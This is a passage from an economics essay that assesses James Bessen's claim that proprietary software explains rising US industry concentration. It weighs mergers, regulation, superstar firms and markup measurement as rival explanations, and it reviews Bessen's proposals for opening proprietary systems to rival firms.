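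Bessen accepts that standard technology can also favour large firms. He gives the example of mainframe computers, which were worth their high fixed cost only to firms with many transactions to process. That advantage faded when time-sharing services let smaller firms rent access. Proprietary systems may spread to rivals more slowly, so their effect on concentration should last longer. This is a good reason to expect proprietary IT to matter more, but the instrument still can't separate its effect from that of standard technology.

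Another force that grew after 1980 could produce the same results if it affected industries with seated work more than others. The placebo test cannot rule this out, because such a force would have had little effect in 1977 either. For example, workers often sit to sew clothes or assemble small electronic parts, and American factories in both industries later lost many sales to imports. If imports drove out the weaker producers, the survivors' share of domestic output would have risen even if software had no effect. Bessen responds to this kind of objection by adding measures of other possible causes to his regressions and checking whether the coefficient on IT share changes much.

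## Mergers, regulation, superstar firms and markups as rival explanations

Mergers are the most direct alternative to Bessen's explanation, since a firm that buys a competitor gains its market share at once. Gustavo Grullon, Yelena Larkin and Roni Michaely argue for this explanation in *Are US Industries Becoming More Concentrated?*, published in the Review of Finance. They found that concentration and profit margins rose together over two decades while antitrust enforcement declined, and that greater efficiency did not explain the higher margins. They suspect that either lax enforcement or changing technology raised barriers to entry, so their account leaves some room for Bessen's.

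In the December 2017 draft, Bessen tests the merger explanation by adding an index of merger activity to his regressions. Its coefficient is −2.82, with a standard error of 4.41. The negative sign would link mergers to lower concentration, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −11.5 to 5.8, so the true effect could be positive or negative. The test could also easily miss a real effect because of what the index leaves out. It covers only acquisitions by listed companies from 1985 to 2001, so it excludes purchases by private firms and every deal during his main sample period, 2002 to 2012. It also counts deals without measuring how strictly the authorities reviewed them.

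Barkai, Karger and Loring (2024), in *M&A and the Rise of Concentration*, used much better data, confidential Census records that show which firm owned each establishment from 1982 to 2012. For each five-year period, they kept each establishment's sales at their initial level and assigned it to its later owner. Suppose the top four firms sell $40 million of an industry's $100 million, and one of them then buys a competitor with sales of $5 million. The new ownership raises the concentration ratio from 40 to 45 percent. If the actual ratio five years later is 48 percent, mergers contributed 5 of the 8 points.

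By this method, mergers contributed 4.0 points, or 44 percent, of the 9.1-point rise in the sales-weighted average concentration ratio. Their share falls to about a third when the effect of sales moving between sectors is removed. It was largest in manufacturing, at 6 of 7.6 points, and smallest in wholesale trade, at 18 percent. In retail, mergers contributed less than 40 percent of the 23.7-point rise.

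These figures contradict Bessen's null result on mergers, but they are compatible with a large effect of IT. Adding his 3.4 points to the 4.0 from mergers gives 7.4, which is still below 9.1. Manufacturing is harder to reconcile with his results, because mergers leave only 1.6 points there for all other causes, less than half of what his average estimate would attribute to IT. His comparison of the top four firms with the rest could have helped to separate internal growth from acquisitions, but it excludes manufacturing.

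The two causes can also overlap. A chain with an excellent stock-control system may buy a competitor because the system would make the competitor's shops more profitable. Barkai and colleagues would attribute the immediate gain in market share to the merger, although the system was the reason for merging.

The figures also do not show how much difference stricter enforcement would have made. Some of these deals were probably too small for any authority to block. Barkai and colleagues tested this by comparing each deal with the 1968 and 1982 US merger guidelines, but in November 2024 the Census Bureau had not yet cleared the results for release.

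Amorim Cabaco (2025) examines 23,620 deals involving listed US companies from 1977 to 2024 and concludes that mergers concentrate market power. *M&As, Innovation and Superstar Firms* (2025) covers 8,314 listed companies worldwide and finds that acquiring a firm with patents raised the buyer's markup by an average of 2 percent. The effect was larger for American buyers and seems to come mainly from the acquired patents, which keep knowledge from spreading to competitors. Bessen also worries about technology that does not spread, but in this study the leading firms bought their advantage instead of developing it.

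### Regulation and lobbying

Regulation can favour large firms for much the same reason that software can, because compliance often has a fixed cost. A rule that costs every firm $1 million a year equals 10 percent of revenue for a firm with $10 million in sales, but 0.1 percent for a firm with $1 billion. Large firms can also afford to lobby for rules that suit them.

In *The Failure of Free Entry*, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019) examined whether new firms enter industries with a high Tobin's Q, the ratio of existing firms' market value to the cost of replacing their assets. A high Q suggests that an industry is profitable and should attract newcomers. Industries with a high Q did attract more new firms until the late 1990s, but the relation then disappeared. Gutiérrez and Philippon found that regulation and lobbying could explain the change, while growing economies of scale and the cost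 of technology could not. Regulation held back small firms relative to large ones, especially in industries that lobbied heavily.

Economist Shikhar Singla reached a similar result using the regulatory costs that government agencies publish. As these costs rose, large firms grew and small firms shrank, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*.

This is a serious challenge to Bessen, because he gives large fixed costs as one of the main reasons proprietary IT favours the leaders. However, concentration depends on more than the entry of new firms. The top four can also gain on competitors that have been in the industry for decades, and Bessen found no association between his measure of entry and rising concentration.

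Bessen does not reject regulation as a cause. In 2016, he attributed a substantial part of the growth in corporate profits to regulation and political activity. In the December 2017 draft, he links regulation to about 1.6 percentage points of growth in operating margins, half of the total increase of 3.2 points. This figure concerns margins, not market shares.

The effects of regulation and software are also hard to separate. Banks, for example, need software to comply with financial rules, so an increase in regulation could raise IT share. Part of the effect that a regression attributes to IT might then be due to regulation.

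### The European comparison

David Autor and his co-authors argue in a passage quoted in The Business Standard's *What if companies get big because they're better?* that if American antitrust policy or lobbying were the main cause of rising concentration, concentration should have risen less in places with different policies. Antitrust enforcement in the European Union has, if anything, become stricter, but concentration appears to have risen there too. In ten European economies, the largest 10 percent of companies increased their share of sales in the average industry by 2 to 3 percentage points between 2001 and 2012.

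A cause common to both continents, such as technology, fits this pattern better than a change in US policy. But the European evidence gives no particular support to software as the cause. If Bessen's explanation is right, the largest increases should be at least in the sectors where firms develop many systems of their own, yet digital-intensive sectors did not drive the increase in Europe.

Policy may still explain why the two continents differ. In *How EU Markets Became More Competitive Than US Markets*, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2018) report that European markets now have lower concentration, lower excess profits and lower regulatory barriers to entry than American ones. American markets were more competitive until the 1990s. Gutiérrez and Philippon attribute the reversal partly to the independence of the EU's regulators. Member states preferred an independent authority to one that politicians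 from another country might influence.

In NBER's *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration*, Philippon writes that retail and wholesale trade seem to fit the view that efficient firms have grown, while telecommunications fits the view that established firms have kept competitors out. For telecommunications, he cites high American prices for mobile phone and broadband services. Concentration should go together with low productivity and investment if barriers to entry cause it, and with high productivity and investment if efficiency does. Philippon's account supports Bessen in retail, where concentration has risen most, but weakens any claim that software is the main cause in every industry.

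### Superstar firms and trade

Autor, Dorn, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, agree with Bessen that sales have moved to the most productive firms, but they explain the shift differently. In their model, customers become more responsive to price, perhaps because of globalisation or because the internet makes prices easier to compare. A firm that was already more productive than its competitors then attracts more customers, even if its lead has not grown.

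Bessen's model can represent both explanations. In the earlier example, four of the industry's 20 firms are 10 percent more productive than the others. In the rival explanation, σ, which measures how readily customers switch, rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the four leaders' share of sales rises from about 21.2 percent to about 23.2 percent with no change in anyone's technology. In Bessen's explanation, σ stays at 0.8 and the leaders' productivity advantage grows from zero to 10 percent, which raises their share from 20 percent to the same 23.2 percent, so a concentration ratio alone isn't enough to tell which change occurred.

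The productivity gap between the largest firms and the rest can help distinguish between these explanations. *The Policy Challenge of Artificial Intelligence* (Bessen 2018) found that revenue per employee grew at about the same rate at the 50 largest listed US companies as at other listed companies from 1980 to 1999, but much faster at the largest from 2000 to 2014. Bessen later found the same long-term divergence in Census data between the top four firms in each industry and the rest, with a slight reversal in the most recent period.

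Bessen's explanation predicts a widening gap, but the superstar explanation could produce some of it too. If customers move to the leaders, the leaders can spread their fixed staff over more sales, and their revenue per employee rises even if their technology is no better.

Bessen argues that foreign competition is not the main cause because concentration rose in almost all sectors, whereas foreign competition should have raised it most in the industries most exposed to it. He also controls for imports in his regressions and still attributes most of the rise to IT. This eases the worry that imports happened to hit industries with many seated workers, such as clothing. Controlling for imports does not rule out online price comparison, the other source of competition that Autor, Dorn and colleagues suggest, because it would affect retail much more than imports do.

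The fall in the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, is also consistent with both the superstar-firm and IT explanations. Autor, Dorn and colleagues attribute it to the growth of firms that spend a small part of their revenue on wages. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that IT also lowers the labour share, because it raises firms' sales more than their employment. IT and easier switching by customers may both have contributed, since a productivity advantage is worth more to a firm when its customers switch easily.

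### Whether markups have risen

The argument that competition has weakened rests largely on markups. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, 2020) estimated that the sales-weighted average markup of listed US companies rose from 21 percent over marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. The rise came mainly from companies with high markups, and the median hardly changed.

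Companies don't report marginal cost, so De Loecker and colleagues had to infer markups from their accounts:

markup = θ × sales / variable costs

Here θ is the percentage by which output grows when the firm uses 1 percent more variable inputs. They measured variable costs by the cost of goods sold, an accounting category that includes materials and the wages of production workers. If θ is 0.85 and a firm spends $70 million on these costs for every $100 million of sales, its markup is 0.85 × 100/70, or about 1.21.

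The main objection is that this category leaves out many of a modern firm's costs. Suppose the firm saves $10 million on warehouse workers by spending $10 million more on software developers, whose pay it records as an administrative cost. Its total costs and prices do not change, but the measured markup rises to 0.85 × 100/60, or about 1.42. The economist James Traina (2018) included selling and administrative costs and found that markups had risen much less. The objection is especially relevant to Bessen's explanation because a shift towards proprietary software could raise measured markups even if no firm gained power over prices.

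De Loecker and colleagues reply that administrative costs do not belong in marginal cost because they are largely fixed. They also find that average profits rose from about 1 to 8 percent of sales, so higher overheads cannot account for the whole increase in markups. But profits are hard to measure too. ITIF's *Monopoly Myths* (2020) suggests that accounts may undervalue software, brands and research. If so, they also understate depreciation and overstate profits. Philippon has largely dismissed this as an explanation for rising profits.

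The evidence on prices fits neither the market-power explanation nor Bessen's well. Carlton (2020), in *Some Observations on Claims That Rising Market Power ...*, observes that the firms that are growing seem to be the most productive ones. Their productivity has led to higher margins without higher prices, but also without the lower prices one might expect. If leading firms were simply exploiting customers, prices should have risen. In Bessen's model, where markups stay constant, the leaders should have cut prices as their costs fell. Customers may instead have gained through better products or more choice, which are easy to miss in price comparisons.

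### Bessen's estimates for operating margins

In the December 2017 draft, Bessen tests whether IT can explain the higher margins of listed companies. Operating margins rose by 3.2 percentage points between 2000 and 2014. IT accounts for 0.9 points of this increase in an ordinary regression, and for about 3.5 points, more than the whole increase, in a regression that uses the sedentariness index as an instrument.

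The gap matters because only the higher figure supports the claim, which Bessen repeated in 2018, that IT explains most of the growth in margins. Measurement error could explain the gap. IT share is a rough measure, and random errors in it make an ordinary estimate too low, which a valid instrument corrects. But the same errors should also have lowered the ordinary estimate for concentration, and there the instrumented estimate was the smaller of the two (1.53 against 1.99). Alternatively, margins may have grown in industries with much seated work for other reasons, such as valuable brands or standard software, which would make the instrumented estimate too high.

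Regulation's importance relative to IT also depends on which IT estimate is used. With the lower one, regulation would be the larger cause, at 1.6 points. If the contributions can simply be added, the two would account for 2.5 points, leaving 0.7 points for everything else, including weaker competition. With the higher estimate, they would add up to 5.1 points, so something else must have lowered margins by almost 2 points.

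Bessen reports that margins show no upward trend once he accounts for IT and other intangible assets, and he takes this as evidence against a general decline in competition. However, the test cannot detect a decline in competition that software itself caused. If a firm can raise its prices because no competitor can match the service its proprietary system provides, the higher margin appears in the regression as an effect of IT, even though it reflects market power. Bessen himself cites OECD research that associates digitisation with higher markups.

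By June 2019 the abstract no longer mentioned margins, although Bessen kept "profit margins" among the paper's keywords on SSRN. The estimates above therefore come from the draft.

### From antitrust to access

In 2017, Bessen saw no reason for general alarm about antitrust, and in 2018 he repeated that rising concentration alone was not troubling. He was more concerned that new technology was failing to spread. If only leading firms benefit from it, average productivity grows slowly and pay becomes more unequal, because more productive firms pay better. His proposals in 2018 included limits on noncompete agreements, which stop employees from taking their skills to a competitor, and possibly compulsory licensing of patents.

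Bessen (2021), in *Unlocking Frontier Technology*, used the automatic transmission to illustrate the problem. General Motors introduced it in 1940 and licensed it to competitors, including Ford. By the early 1950s, every major American carmaker offered one. Walmart has less reason to license its logistics system to a competitor such as Sears. The two chains might then compete harder and both earn less, so neither has an incentive to make the deal, even though customers would gain.

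By then, Bessen also had evidence that leading firms had become harder to displace. In a statement quoted by EnterpriseAM, he said the chance that one of an industry's top four firms would lose its place within four years had fallen from over 20 percent to around 10 percent. He dates the higher figure to the late 1990s and reports that the decline occurred in just those industries where top firms had invested in proprietary IT. This pattern supports his explanation better than a general fall in displacement would. It also makes rising concentration look less harmless, because a secure leader has less reason to keep improving. Bessen therefore advised antitrust authorities to watch dominant firms carefully, though he still did not consider size itself the problem.

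*The New Goliaths* (2022) makes a fuller case for opening proprietary systems to other firms. Bessen's examples include Amazon, which turned its internal computing infrastructure into a service anyone can rent. He also cites IBM, which began selling software separately from its computers around 1970, while under antitrust pressure, and so helped an independent software industry develop. He wants policy to encourage such steps and sometimes require them.

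A reviewer in the New York Journal of Books criticises Bessen's *The New Goliaths* for tracing slow growth, inequality, declining entrepreneurship and concentration to a single cause. The evidence on mergers and regulation partly supports that criticism, at least for concentration. The reviewer does credit Bessen with not blaming weak antitrust enforcement.

Other critics accept much of his explanation but see less need to intervene. ITIF's *Monopoly Myths* (2021) argues that firms that gain market share by investing in software and skills are competing as they should, and that any policy problem lies with the firms that fail to catch up. Bessen agrees that customers benefit from large systems. He argues that large firms used to keep costs down by limiting choice, whereas software now lets them offer variety at low cost. He and ITIF disagree about whether lagging firms could catch up by themselves.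 Bessen thinks many cannot obtain the technology or skilled staff they would need.

Forcing leaders to share their systems could reduce their incentive to build them, just as the strong competitor in the earlier example halved the value of a new system and made it not worth building. Bessen acknowledges this trade-off but argues that incentives to innovate have grown stronger while the spread of technology has slowed, citing the increase in patents and in lawsuits over trade secrets. He concedes that this evidence is "hardly conclusive", since more patents and lawsuits may only show that firms are defending their technology more aggressively.
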